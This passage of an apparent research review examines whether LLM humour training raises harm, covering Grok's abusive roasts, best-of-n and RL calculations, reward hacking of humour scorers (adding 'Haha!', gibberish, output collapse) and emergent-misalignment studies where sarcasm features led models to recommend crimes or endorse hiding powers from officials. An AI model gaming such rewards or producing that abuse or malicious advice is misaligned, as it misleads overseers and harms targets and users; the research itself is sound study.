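The same month, an X user asked Grok in German for a vulgar roast of the Swiss finance minister, Karin Keller-Sutter. Hirt and Luthi (2026) report in *Swiss finance minister sues for defamation over Grok-created post* that the result used expletives about her and her work. The user called it a "harmless technical exercise" and deleted it within two days. Keller-Sutter filed a criminal complaint against persons unknown, asking prosecutors to examine whether those responsible at X had knowingly made a tool that people could use to commit offences. Prosecutors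 in Bern then opened an investigation, according to Swissinfo's *Criminal investigation launched after Swiss minister’s chatbot misogyny complaint*.

Grok's replies to critics attributed the posts to users' prompts. MyJoyOnline quotes one reply that said the posts appeared "strictly because users prompted me explicitly for vulgar roasts", and LBC quotes another that called the Hillsborough post a response to a request for "vulgar football banter". A chatbot's explanation of its own output is also generated text, so it isn't evidence of the cause. In this case, though, the prompts support the explanation, because users did ask for vulgarity.

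xAI also offers insults as a feature. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Urges You To Use Grok Unhinge Mode These Holidays* describes an adults-only voice mode that shouts and curses, and that Musk recommended for roasting people at parties. The practice continued after the complaints. On 29 August 2026, Musk publicly asked Grok to roast the singer Billie Eilish over her criticism of capitalism, as described in PinkNews' *Elon Musk publicly asks Grok for ‘vulgar’ roast of Billie Eilish* (2026).

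These cases show that a widely used chatbot would write abuse when asked. They don't show that a request for humour produced the abuse, because the users asked for humour and abuse together. Comedian personas raise the same difficulty when the comedian is known for insults. In the Swiss case, Hirt and Luthi report that Grok ended by asking whether the user wanted something more extreme or another target. This offer to escalate went beyond the request, but it may have more to do with keeping the conversation going than with being funny.

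A better test would ask for four posts about the same football club: a plain one, a funny one, an insulting one, and one that is both funny and insulting. Comparing the first two would show whether humour adds harm when the prompt doesn't ask for any. Comparing the last two would show whether presenting abuse as a joke makes it harsher or makes a model more willing to write it. A model that refuses to insult the victims of a disaster but agrees to "roast" them has a safety problem that involves humour, even if its ordinary jokes are harmless.

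## What happens when funniness is the selection rule or the training reward?

If humour scores and harm rise together, keeping the funniest of several jokes makes the output more harmful, by an amount that is simple to calculate. Training on the score could in principle raise harm further. But most models trained on a humour score learned to score well without becoming much funnier, and hardly anyone has measured harm before and after training.

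### Keeping the funniest of n

Give each joke a humour score H and a harm score T, both rescaled to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If the two are jointly normal with correlation r, then

T = rH + √(1 − r²) × E

where E is the part of harm that has nothing to do with humour. A program that picks the joke with the highest H takes no account of E, so E still averages zero among the winners. Their average harm is therefore

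r × m(n)

where m(n) is the expected value of the largest of n draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 1.16 for n = 5 and 2.51 for n = 100. Using twenty times as many candidates only about doubles the effect, so much of the rise in harm comes with the first few.

Dogra and colleagues found a correlation of 0.21 between humour and toxicity in models' jokes. With that correlation, choosing the funniest of five candidates raises average toxicity by 0.24 standard deviations, and choosing the funniest of a hundred raises it by 0.53. To convert these increases into rates, we count a joke as toxic if its toxicity, T, exceeds a cutoff. If 35% of the original jokes are toxic, the cutoff is 0.385 standard deviations above their average. Raising the average by 0.24 then puts about 44% of jokes above the cutoff. The rest of this table uses the same method.

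| Toxic share of all jokes | Best of 5 | Best of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 35% | 44% | 56% |
| 3% | 5% | 8% |
| 0.3% | 0.6% | 1.2% |

The LLM judge labelled 35% of Dogra and colleagues' jokes toxic. Newer models start from a much lower rate. In the baseline condition of *Refusal is Not Safety! Benchmarking Latent Safety Risks of LLM-Driven Content Humorization*, the share of jokes containing a subtle stereotype ranged from 2.7% to 5.9% across models. If the same correlation applies, the 3% row is therefore a better guide to newer models.

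Selecting for funniness increases rare harms by a larger factor than common ones. Picking the funniest of 100 jokes multiplies a 35% harm rate by 1.6 and a 0.3% rate by about four. A developer who found one toxic joke in 330 when testing the model would find one in about 85 among the selected jokes.

The correlation for stereotypes was only 0.10. The judge labelled 58% of jokes stereotyped, and that share would rise to 63% with best-of-5 selection and 68% with best-of-100.

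If funnier jokes tend to be less offensive, selecting for funniness makes the jokes safer. Among the human raters in Meaney and colleagues' reanalysis, humour and general offence correlated at −0.13. Selecting jokes by these raters' tastes would cut a 35% rate to about 30% with five candidates and 24% with a hundred. So whether selection makes jokes more or less safe depends on whose sense of humour the scorer represents.

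### What the calculation assumes

The toxicity figures probably overstate the effect in one respect. Dogra and colleagues' correlation covers jokes on thousands of setups, so it may partly reflect differences between setups. Those differences don't affect best-of-n, which compares jokes on a single setup. If the correlation within a setup were half as strong, best-of-5 would raise the toxic share from 35% to 40% instead of 44%.

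The calculation also assumes that the candidates are independent. A model that writes the same joke three times in five attempts gives the program only three different jokes to choose from. On the other hand, three-level harm labels are crude, which usually weakens a correlation, so the underlying correlation could be stronger than 0.21.

Selecting for humour raises the harm score, but not necessarily the harm readers perceive. In the earlier example, where both scores wrongly included edginess, picking the best of five jokes by humour score would make the jokes about half a standard deviation edgier. Their harm scores would rise too, but readers would find them no more harmful.

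The least safe assumption is that the link between humour and harm is equally strong at every level of funniness. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive a formula that doesn't need it. They apply it to sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users' mistaken beliefs, but it holds for any trait. Let g be 1 for a harmful joke and 0 for a harmless one, and let U be the share of the model's jokes that score no higher than this one. Selection then changes the harmful share by

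n × Cov(g, Uⁿ⁻¹)

where Cov is the covariance across the original model's jokes. Selection multiplies each joke's probability by n × Uⁿ⁻¹. With five candidates, that factor is 0.3 for a joke of median funniness and 3.3 for one that beats 90% of the others. With a hundred candidates, the joke that beats 90% almost never wins, as its factor is 0.003, while a joke that beats 99% has a factor of 37. Best-of-100 therefore depends almost entirely on the funniest few per cent of jokes, and a correlation across all jokes may say little about those.

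For example, suppose that 35% of a model's jokes are toxic and that they fill every place between the 50th and 85th percentiles for humour. Toxicity then correlates with humour rank at about 0.44. Picking the funnier of two jokes raises the toxic share to 47%, but the share is 41% when picking the funniest of five, 20% with ten, and practically zero with a hundred. Benign violation theory makes it plausible that toxic jokes would be fairly funny but never the funniest, since it implies that funniness peaks at a moderate violation.

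The opposite could also happen if toxic jokes are mostly unfunny but a few are the funniest of all. Picking the funniest joke from a small batch would then reduce toxicity, while picking it from a very large batch would increase it.

### Training with a penalty for drift

With the usual penalty for drifting from the original model, the goal of reinforcement learning on a humour score is to maximise

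average H − β × drift

where β sets the strength of the penalty. Drift is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average of log(p/p₀) over the trained model's jokes. Here p is the probability that the trained model gives a joke, and p₀ is the probability that the original model gave it.

At the optimum, moving a little probability from one joke to another can't improve the total. That requires H − β log(p/p₀) to be the same for every joke, and rearranging gives

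p is proportional to p₀ × exp(H/β)

In the example about the accountant who opened a bakery, the pun scored 5 and the stereotype scored 7. Suppose the original model writes each half the time. With a strong penalty, β = 10, the stereotype becomes exp(0.2) = 1.22 times as likely as the pun, so its share rises to 55%. Its share is 73% with β = 2 and 98% with β = 0.5.

When the penalty is strong, the change in the harmful share is approximately

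Cov(g, H)/β

In the example, the covariance is 0.5 × 0.5 × (7 − 5) = 0.5, so β = 10 gives a rise of five percentage points, which matches the exact answer. With β = 0.5 the approximation predicts a rise of 100 points from a starting share of 50%, which is impossible. The simple formula therefore describes only the beginning of training. Shapira and colleagues give an exact version, in which exp(H/β) replaces H in the covariance. (They use β for the inverse of the penalty used here.)

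The covariance equals p(1 − p) times the gap in average score between harmful and harmless jokes, where p is now the share of jokes that are harmful. For the same gap, a model that starts with a harmful share of 3% initially sees that share rise by about an eighth as many percentage points as a model that starts at 35%. If a model never writes a harmful joke, this process cannot increase the share.

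If the scores are jointly normal, training that raises humour by k standard deviations raises harm by rk standard deviations, where r is the correlation between the two, just as selection does. But training isn't limited to a fixed batch of candidates. Selection would need about two million candidates per joke to raise the average humour score by five standard deviations. If training achieved the same increase and the correlation stayed at 0.21, a 35% toxic rate would become 75% and a 3% rate would become 20%.

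### Why the correlation may not hold

Those last figures are not a forecast, because r describes the original model's jokes and heavy training produces very different ones. The factor exp(H/β) also gives more weight to extreme scores as the penalty weakens. Shapira and colleagues show that rare outputs with very high scores can reverse the direction of the change.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines a proxy as a measure that correlates with the true goal under some starting behaviour, and reward hacking as optimising that proxy in a way that leaves the true goal worse off than the starting behaviour did. In its traffic example, higher average speed normally goes with shorter commutes, but a controller trained to raise average speed does worse on the true goal than typical human drivers. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) links such failures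 to Goodhart's law, which holds that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure.

During humour training, the score can stop correlating with what people find funny and with harm. Harm may rise much faster than r implies if insults are the easiest way to raise the score. If nonsense is easier, the jokes may get worse without any rise in harm.

### Rewards for banter

Larson looked for flaws of this kind in a reward for good-humoured office conversation, testing two ways of measuring humour.

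One was a test for surprise. A model predicted an ordinary continuation of the conversation and another with a twist. A reply passed if its meaning, represented as a list of numbers, was far enough from the ordinary continuation and closer to the twist. Larson then shuffled the words in some replies, and 13 of 50 shuffled replies passed, compared with 12 of 50 witty ones. The test couldn't separate clever replies from gibberish, because both can be unexpected. A fluency check caught the shuffled replies, but the combined test also rejected some witty ones, and Larson abandoned it.

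The other measure was the probability that an audience model would respond with laughter. Adding "Haha!" to a reply multiplied that probability by almost 600 on average. The partner's laughter also raised the score, so the model being trained could get credit for amusement it hadn't caused. Larson removed laughter from both speakers' text before scoring, which blocked most of these ways of inflating the score, although "xD" and three emoji still raised it. Larson found these weaknesses by testing the scorer, and the trained model did not noticeably exploit the ones that remained.

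Larson trained Qwen3-30B-A3B in three successive runs. The combined score in the table covers humour, staying on topic, avoiding repetition and keeping to the format. Each figure is the change from the original model.

| Run | Main change | Combined score | Humour part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Predicted laughter gets 30% of the weight | +0.059 | Almost none |
| 2 | Predicted laughter gets 60% of the weight | +0.026 | +0.0032 |
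| 3 | Laughter removed before scoring, and a larger set of trainable weights | +0.090 | +0.0092 |

Before the final run, Larson set a target of 0.015 for the humour part of the score. Two repeat tests of the same trained model on new conversations both fell short, at 0.0148 and 0.0086. The number of conversations with a combined score of zero fell from 184 to 110 in 1,000. The model mostly learned to avoid obvious failures such as drifting off topic.

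On Larson's scale, a gain of 0.0092 means laughter became about 18% more likely. But in the first run's evaluation, the audience model's typical predicted probability of laughter was below one in a million. The reward therefore measured small changes in a tiny probability, which may be one reason the trained model learned so little from it.

Larson measured flaws in the reward but did not measure harm. Raters could use the saved conversations to check whether the trained model's replies to teasing had become meaner. But the gain in humour was so small that a correlation of 0.21 would predict a change in harm of only about two hundredths of a standard deviation. Finding no difference would therefore be very weak evidence that training for humour does not increase harm.

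### Captions and talking cats

A scorer trained on human ratings can have the same problem. For a master's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology, *Generating humor with information-theoretic reward signals*, Lange (2026) trained a judge on people's ratings of captions from *The New Yorker*'s contest. In 65% of comparisons between two captions for the same cartoon, the judge picked the one people preferred. Lange fine-tuned a small Qwen3 model on good human captions, then trained it by reinforcement learning on the judge's score, sometimes combined with a measure of surprise and relevance.

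With small training steps, the model barely changed, and more than 70% of its captions were identical to those it had written after fine-tuning. With steps a hundred times larger, the average humour score rose from 0.846 to 1.093, but the model gave the same output for all 44 test cartoons. Some runs that collapsed this way ended in the word "myth" repeated over and over, and others in "Looks more like an miracle than an miracle".

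Lange tried to fix the judge by adding gibberish, scored zero for humour, to its training data. Some gibberish still outscored real captions, and the judge's accuracy on human captions fell from 81% to 62%.

People did not prefer the captions written after reinforcement learning, even when the model avoided collapse. In 920 rankings, 46 participants put a caption from the top tenth of human entries first 66% of the time, one from the fine-tuned model 19%, and one from the model with reinforcement learning 15%. In direct comparison, the difference between the two models was too small to tell which was better.

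Lange did not measure harm either. The closest evidence is a manual classification of 1,400 captions by comic device, in which 14 relied on superiority and two on a benign violation. It covers only two cartoons and pools all versions of the model, so it can't show whether training changed anything. When Lange asked participants how to make the captions funnier, four of their 34 suggestions were for darker humour. A reward based on those participants' tastes might have encouraged some edgier captions.

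In *Generating the funniest joke with RL according to GPT-4.1*, the scorer was a much larger model, but the result was similar. When GPT-4.1 was told simply to rate funniness from 1 to 5, Qwen3-8B kept repeating classic jokes. After originality was added to the scoring instructions, Qwen3-8B learned to write absurdities and to add "bonus jokes" at the end, which raised its score. One of its later winning jokes involved a talking cat, a portal to a "Realm of Snacks" and unionising mice. A reader of the post asked Claude 3.7 to rate that joke and got 6 out of 10, then asked again for a completely honest rating and got 3.

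The post doesn't measure harm, but the jokes it describes are silly rather than cruel. In both experiments, training led to nonsense before abuse. This is only weakly reassuring, because the models were small and nonsense was an easy way to score well. A better scorer wouldn't reward nonsense, so any remaining link between stereotypes and high scores would matter more.

### Fine-tuning on the winners

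The largest gain in rated humour came from a simpler method. Ajayi and Mitra fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on jokes that an LLM judge had ranked highest, then compared it with other models in thousands of head-to-head comparisons. On a chess-style rating scale, the original model scored 643 and the fine-tuned one 1,128. A gap that large means the fine-tuned model would win about 94% of direct comparisons with the original.

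Preference training did not measurably improve on this. After DPO on 6,000 pairs, the model's rating was 1,124. A second judge put DPO slightly ahead, at 1,138 against 1,132, but both judges' differences are within the margin of error. A third method, which weighted all 24 jokes for each prompt according to their scores, reached only 1,071.

Ajayi and Mitra conclude that preference training has little left to improve once the fine-tuning jokes are good enough. Their training records suggest instead that the model learned the particular pairs of jokes it was trained on without learning a preference that applied to new ones. DPO's loss measures how badly a model separates chosen jokes from rejected ones, and it starts at 0.693, the value for a model with no preference beyond its starting point. On the training pairs it fell to 0.512, but on held-out pairs the lowest value they report is 0.742,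 worse than at the start. If the preference didn't carry over to new jokes, the result doesn't show what successful preference training would do to humour or to harm.

The fine-tuned model would have been an ideal subject for a harm test, since its humour rating had risen so much. Ajayi and Mitra did not run one, although three details bear on safety:

- The instructions for writing the training jokes banned racism, sexism, slurs and mockery of vulnerable groups.
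- The judge could tag a losing joke as offensive, and did so in 0.5% of about 42,000 comparisons. It had no such tag for winners, so an offensive joke that won would not appear in this figure.
- One printed joke by the fine-tuned model, which Ajayi and Mitra themselves label offensive, turns a headline about police stations in Ethiopia into an insult about "Ethiopian public hygiene".

A model that was later fine-tuned on 998 jokes by a stand-up comedian also produced a joke with a national stereotype, combining a dispute with China, fried rice and a "kung-fu chop". The model's humour rating was far lower, at 666. These two examples show that models with good or poor humour ratings can produce stereotyped jokes, but not how often they do.

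Selection also changed the mix of comic styles in the training data, although nobody had asked for that. Each of six styles supplied a sixth of the original jokes, but the shares were very different after the judge had ranked them.

| Style | All jokes | Fine-tuning set | Chosen in DPO | Rejected in DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurotic | 17% | 24% | 28% | 6% |
| Absurdist | 17% | 20% | 22% | 13% |
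| Cynic | 17% | 19% | 21% | 11% |
| Observer | 17% | 17% | 16% | 17% |
| Optimist | 17% | 12% | 9% | 22% |
| Wordsmith | 17% | 9% | 5% | 31% |

Selecting for funniness removed many of the puns and wholesome jokes, which are probably the least likely to hurt anyone. But the harshest style, the Cynic, which was told to make savage jokes about institutions and human nature, gained less from selection than the Neurotic, whose anxiety was meant to be directed at itself. These results depend on a single judge, and one that rated puns higher would have produced a different mix.

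*Enhancing humour in Large Language Models* (Karabassis, 2025), a student project at the University of Edinburgh, also reports that fine-tuning made models funnier. Karabassis trained three models on humorous Reddit replies, and the ratings of the best one, Gemma, improved by about 27%. The LLM judges took on personalities based on four styles of humour, one of them aggressive. Apart from basic data cleaning, Karabassis treated offensive content as outside the project's scope.

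### One measurement of harm before and after

An older study, *CleanComedy*, comes closest to the missing test. Vikhorev, Galimzianova and colleagues (2024) collected English and Russian jokes, then removed near-duplicates, jokes that classifiers marked as toxic, and all jokes about topics such as religion, nationality and disability. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on the remaining jokes, about 44,000 in English and 41,000 in Russian, then trained it further on 1,000 jokes in each language that volunteers had rated for humour from 1 to 5.

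That further training pushed the model's probability for each joke towards a target based on the joke's average rating. The target was (s − 1)/4 for a rating of s, so a joke rated 3 had a target of 0.5. This was meant to make funny jokes more likely and unfunny ones less likely. But the probability of any complete joke is tiny, far below almost all of these targets. Unless Vikhorev and colleagues adjusted for length, the method would have made nearly all the rated jokes more likely, with a larger increase for the funny ones.

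At least three volunteers then rated each of 100 jokes from each version of the model for humour and said whether they found it inappropriate. Toxicity in the table is the share of answers that called a joke inappropriate.

| Jokes | English humour | English toxicity | Russian humour | Russian toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model before humour ratings | 2.11 | 13.4% | 1.68 | 4.0% |
| Model after humour ratings | 2.02 | 15.4% | 1.74 | 3.3% |
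| Human jokes, unfiltered | 2.72 | 26.1% | 2.77 | 20.9% |
| Human jokes, filtered | 2.96 | 11.4% | 2.84 | 11.4% |

In English, toxicity rose slightly while the jokes became less funny, and in Russian it fell slightly while they became funnier. These changes are too small to interpret, though neither pattern fits the idea that funnier means more harmful. With about 300 answers per group, the English rise comes from roughly six extra "yes" answers and the Russian fall from two fewer. The changes in humour could also be due to chance. Since the training didn't clearly make the model funnier, the study can't show how a real gain in funniness would affect harm.

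The human jokes are more informative. Filtering halved toxicity in both languages, and volunteers rated the filtered jokes slightly funnier. The difference was negligible in Russian, and the larger difference in English may be partly due to the removal of duplicates and weak topics. Almost none of the volunteers were native English speakers, and most were in their twenties. Still, the comparison shows no sign that removing toxic jokes made the collection less funny.

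Vikhorev and colleagues suggest that their Russian models scored poorly because clean training data had made them boring, and write that less toxic jokes had lower humour scores. But in their own ratings of human jokes, the less toxic jokes had higher humour scores. In English, GPT-4o's jokes were also funnier and less toxic than those of either fine-tuned model, with a humour score of 3.02 and a toxicity rate of 9.3%.

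No later study appears to have trained a model on a humour reward and measured harm in its jokes before and after. Some experiments raised humour ratings, but only one experiment tested for harm, and it didn't clearly raise humour.

Such a test would need many more jokes than *CleanComedy* used. Suppose training raised humour by one standard deviation and the correlation of 0.21 held. A toxicity rate of 13.4% would then rise to about 18.5%, and detecting that rise reliably would take about 800 jokes from each version of the model. For a newer model, the rate might rise from 3% to just under 5%, and the test would need nearly 2,000 jokes from each version.

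## Does training in humour change behaviour outside jokes?

Training a model to be playful can change how it writes about other things, but there is little evidence so far that it weakens safety. The most worrying results concern sarcasm, and they may be partly due to judges taking sarcastic answers literally.

The concern began in early 2025, when Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which the assistant wrote insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, which was the first known case of emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues produced the same effect by fine-tuning GPT-4o on incorrect answers about car maintenance. They asked the model for ten quick ways to make money, and its first three suggestions were to rob a bank, start a Ponzi scheme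 and counterfeit money.

Reinforcement learning had a similar result. A reasoning model rewarded for inaccurate answers became more broadly misaligned, even though the reward was only a single score for each answer, as it is in humour training. Some models trained this way referred in their written reasoning to another character, such as "AntiGPT" or an "edgy persona".

### Which character would say this?

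Those references fit the leading explanation of emergent misalignment. A language model first learns to imitate many kinds of characters from its training text, and later training selects one of them, the helpful assistant. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) explains that, under this account, fine-tuning on insecure code moves the model towards malicious, subversive or sarcastic characters because such code fits them better than it fits a competent assistant.

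Bayes' rule gives a rough picture of the process:

P(character | examples) is proportional to P(character) × P(examples | character)

Suppose a model starts out 99% helpful assistant and 1% prankster, and each piece of bad advice is ten times as likely to come from the prankster as from the assistant. The prankster's share rises to 9% after one example, 50% after two and 91% after three. Real training adjusts the weights gradually and doesn't perform this calculation. But the idea explains how narrow examples can have broad effects, since a prankster who gives bad advice about cars would probably give bad advice about money too.

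On this account, the effect of humour training depends on what kind of character would plausibly tell the jokes. A friendly assistant might well say "He kneaded the dough", so training on puns should do little to change the character. A long run of jokes about a nationality's stupidity would fit an internet troll much better. Context also matters, because even a clean pun suggests an uncaring character if it is the whole answer to a question about chest pain.

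*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* suggests that harmful fine-tuning may also damage a model's ability to keep its characters distinct. Its experiments used insecure code, not jokes. If humour training had the same effect, a model might keep its comic voice when the user turned serious.

### Sarcasm inside the model

Wang and colleagues looked for these characters in GPT-4o's activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes text. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into features. Theirs had 2.1 million features, each a direction in the space of activations. Many such features correspond to something a person can recognise, such as a topic or a tone.

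They recorded each feature's average activation on 44 test prompts before and after training on bad advice, and kept the 1,000 features that had risen most. Then they tested each one by steering, which means changing the activations h while the model writes:

h becomes h + c × d

Here d is the feature's direction and c sets the strength. If the feature drives misalignment, a positive c should make the original model misaligned, and a negative c should make a misaligned model behave better. The strength was limited so that at most 10% of answers became incoherent.

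Ten features controlled misalignment most strongly. The strongest was a "toxic persona" feature, which is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Three others respond to sarcastic advice, sarcasm and satire in reported speech, and sarcasm in fiction. Another three, less closely related to sarcasm or satire, respond to ironic descriptions of what not to do, understatement and scathing reviews. The remaining three respond to kinds of fiction and first-person narrative.

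In chat data, the three main sarcasm features are most active when a user tells the model to be a sarcastic assistant. So features that respond to a request for a comic style can also push the model towards misaligned answers. But their effects differ. Steering with the toxic persona feature produced more illegal recommendations but no more factual errors. The sarcasm and satire feature could produce factual errors, perhaps because a sarcastic speaker often states the opposite of the truth.

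In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) examined four open-weight models and found that misalignment training also strengthened features for sarcasm, along with those for deception and manipulation. Steering an aligned model with a single feature made as many as 62% of its answers misaligned. They then traced the features to web documents, many of them about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on those documents did not reliably cause misalignment, but fine-tuning on questions and answers generated from the same content did. Training a chatbot on a collection of nasty jokes may therefore do less damage than training it to answer people's questions with them.

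None of this shows that training on jokes activates the sarcasm features. Wang and colleagues tested only features that had become more active after training on bad advice, so they could have missed a feature for gentle wordplay. Fine-tuning one model on puns and another on put-downs, then measuring the same ten features in each, would show whether training on jokes activates the sarcasm features, and would take fairly little compute.

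Some evidence suggests that malice is closer to rudeness than to humour. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) extracted directions for four traits from OLMo-3 7B at successive points in its training. Each direction was the model's average activations on text with the trait minus its average activations on text without it. The directions for "evil" and "impolite" changed in parallel, which suggests that the two are linked. They did not report the same for "humorous", but that direction had barely emerged by the end of pretraining, so this was only a weak test of whether humour is linked to malice.

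Training on bad advice strengthens some of a model's features and weakens others. According to OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* (2025), the feature that weakened most is tied to the default assistant character, and restoring it almost eliminated misalignment. When researchers steered a model away from this feature, GPT-5 described the answers as "creative, abstract, and whimsical". A whimsical model might therefore be less protected against misalignment. But suppressing features of this kind often did little to make a normal model misaligned, so a less protected model would not necessarily behave worse.

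### Grading an answer that may be a joke

The grader that Wang and colleagues used had a category for satirical or absurd answers, which it counted as incoherent. They resampled incoherent answers, so their main misalignment score leaves out satire, though they measured the rate of satirical answers separately. Excluding satire makes sense in a study of malice, but in a study of a model trained for humour it would remove many of the answers that most need checking.

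Suppose a model trained on jokes answers 100 questions, giving 60 sensible answers, 36 absurd ones and 4 that are seriously harmful. If the grader excludes the absurd answers, the harmful share is 4 out of 64, or about 6%. Counting them as harmless gives 4%, and counting them as harmful gives 40%.

None of these rules works for every joke. If a user asks what to do about a husband she has had enough of, a comic model might tell her to post him to Peru, which hurts nobody. But a joke that names two household cleaners to mix is dangerous, however silly its tone. A grader for comic models should therefore record separately whether an answer is a joke and whether following it could harm someone.

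### Humour followed by bad advice

*Context Awareness* (2026), a blog post from the ARENA research training programme, describes an experiment with the eleven personas from Maiya and colleagues' character training. The researchers fine-tuned each persona on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or encouragement of dangerous sports. They asked eight general questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world. GPT-4.1-mini scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment with human values, and answers scoring 30 or less counted as severely misaligned.

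The intervals below apply the post's own method, the Wilson interval, to the 1,200 answers behind each rate.

| Model and persona | Severely misaligned | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B, no persona | 7.0% | 5.7% to 8.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, humour | 4.4% | 3.4% to 5.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, sycophancy | 4.8% | 3.8% to 6.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, sarcasm | 5.3% | 4.2% to 6.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, misalignment | 6.0% | 4.8% to 7.5% |
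| Llama 3.1 8B, sarcasm | 17.2% | 15.1% to 19.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, loving | 0% | 0% to 0.3% |

On Qwen, every persona had a lower rate than the model with no persona, and the researchers call humour the most protective of the standard personas. The gap between humour and no persona is probably not due to sampling chance. The ranking among personas is much less certain, because humour's interval overlaps heavily with those for sycophancy and sarcasm.

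The intervals also leave out an important source of error, which is how much the results might vary between training runs. The researchers trained only one model for each combination of persona and bad-advice dataset. They also compared all eleven personas with the same three models that had no persona. If those three happened to turn out unusually badly, every persona would look protective.

Most personas were also protective on Llama, but the sarcastic one had the opposite effect. Llama's average alignment score was 65.9 with the sarcastic persona and 85.0 without a persona. Qwen's average was 85.4 with the sarcastic persona and 80.0 without one.

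### Why might a persona protect a model?

The researchers favour the explanation that character training teaches a model to recognise what kind of communication it is dealing with. Each trait is paired with questions about many situations, and the model has to apply the trait differently in each. They point out that the humorous persona's description includes paying attention to context and balancing jokes with sensitivity. A model that has learned when a joke is appropriate might also be less likely to treat bad financial advice as a guide to its whole character.

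Commenters on the post suggested a simpler explanation, that any extra fine-tuning might make a model harder to change later. A control for this would train a model for just as long on neutral material before training it on the bad advice. The researchers agreed and said they were planning such controls, including a persona with bland traits such as reading a message before replying. Without them, the extra training alone could explain the humorous persona's lower rate.

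The misalignment persona also makes their explanation harder to accept. It is described as taking "quiet pleasure in causing harm", yet it too had a lower rate than the model with no persona. Before any bad advice, it scored 98.1 out of 100 on a small set of 80 answers. The researchers think the questions failed to bring out covert harm. If a model trained to be malicious can get nearly full marks on this test, the test could easily miss damage from humour training.

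One commenter argued that the sarcasm result on Llama was unsurprising because blatantly bad advice looks a lot like sarcasm, and Wang and colleagues had found sarcasm features behind it. A model that is already sarcastic might therefore need only a small push. The researchers replied that Llama's worst answers often began "Oh yes" or "Ah yes" and continued in a sneering tone, while Qwen's were often sincere statements of authoritarian views.

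The grading may account for some of this difference. GPT-4.1-mini scored alignment as a single number and had no category for satire. If Llama mocked a terrible idea by pretending to praise it, the judge could have taken the praise as sincere. Other judges ranked the personas consistently in a preliminary check, but they might make the same mistake.

The experiment measures how well a humorous model resists later training on bad advice. Even if humour training improves that resistance, it could also do some damage of its own. Suppose the original model gives no severely misaligned answers and humour training raises the rate to 2%. Training on bad advice then raises the rate to 7% in the original model and 4.4% in the humorous one. The humorous model has resisted the bad advice better, but a developer who never intended to train on bad advice would have been safer with the original. To detect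 that damage, researchers have to test the humorous model before training it on bad advice.

### Humour training on its own

*Side Effects of Character Training* (2026) makes that comparison, using the same eleven personas on Qwen 2.5 7B. The models answered moral dilemmas written for AI systems, such as whether to hide a growing ability from the people in charge. Other models in the comparison then judged pairs of answers against one trait description at a time, without knowing which models had written them. This shows how training on one trait affects all the others.

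The method turns these judgements into a share of trust, t, for each of N models, and reports

score = 1500 + 400 × log₁₀(N × t)

A gain of 140 points therefore means that a model's share is 2.2 times as large as the original model's.

Humour training raised the humour score by 226 points, but it also lowered the score for "goodness", a trait that covers honesty, care for humanity and avoiding harm. Training on every other persona except goodness itself, including the loving and mathematical ones, lowered the goodness score too, so the loss is not specific to humour. *Side Effects of Character Training* suggests that Qwen's original training had already brought the model close to its best on this trait, so almost any further training would make it worse.

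It is also unclear how much of the loss concerns safety. The humorous persona's description calls for levity even on serious topics. A judge looking for a direct and caring answer to a moral dilemma may well mark down an answer that jokes, even if its advice is sound. Joking in such answers would still be a change in behaviour outside jokes, and an unwelcome one for some users, but it is different from helping someone do harm. The dilemmas also don't measure whether the model still refuses dangerous requests.

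Training a sarcastic persona raised its misalignment score by 140 points, more than the 115 points gained by the persona trained to be misaligned. The misaligned persona also gained 52 points on sarcasm. Telling the original model to be sarcastic, without training it, did not produce this link between sarcasm and misalignment.

However, some of the published examples suggest that judges misread the irony. In one dilemma, a system that runs a city's traffic lights can hide its expanded powers from officials. The sarcastic model called the idea "delightfully Orwellian" and described the system as an "autonomous traffic dictator". Most people would take this as mockery of the plan, but the judge treated it as support for deceiving the officials. In another dilemma, the model suggested installing "a proper fail-safe mechanism", and the judge took that as an attempt to create confusion. A user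 in a hurry might misread such answers too, so unclear advice is a drawback of the sarcasm even when the intention is harmless.

The weighting of the judges adds to the problem. The method gives more influence to models that score highly on a trait, on the assumption that they understand it best. For misalignment, the models that seem most misaligned therefore get the most influence. *Side Effects of Character Training* acknowledges that such models may be poor judges. Having people rate the tone and the advice of the sarcastic answers separately would show how much of the 140 points remains.

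### An act or a change of belief

A model that says harmful things in character may or may not have changed in other ways. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) examined what models internally treat as true after different kinds of training. Fine-tuning on a character changed this little, even when the model played the part fluently. Training that caused emergent misalignment changed it well beyond the subject of the training data. The method that produced the humorous and sarcastic personas had an intermediate effect, and on the larger model it began to change what the model treated as true as well as how it spoke.

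If this holds for comic personas, a sarcastic model might state the opposite of the truth while representing the truth internally. That would make its behaviour less worrying than emergent misalignment, but it might be harder to ensure that a larger model is only playing a role.

Training a model on a character can also affect its wider behaviour more than training it on factual errors. In *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 14B on ordinary questions about health, careers or cars, answered in an evil, sycophantic or hallucinating character. The evil character produced much more misalignment than incorrect advice did, and each character carried over from one subject to the others. Incorrect advice alone caused almost no misalignment in these models, unlike in GPT-4o.

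The experiments did not train a humorous character, but the results make it likely that a joking manner learned on one subject would spread to others. The results don't make it likely that this manner would be harmful, because the evil model learned from malicious examples. Comic answers that showed contempt for the user would be closer to that training data than puns would.

### Rude answers without bad advice

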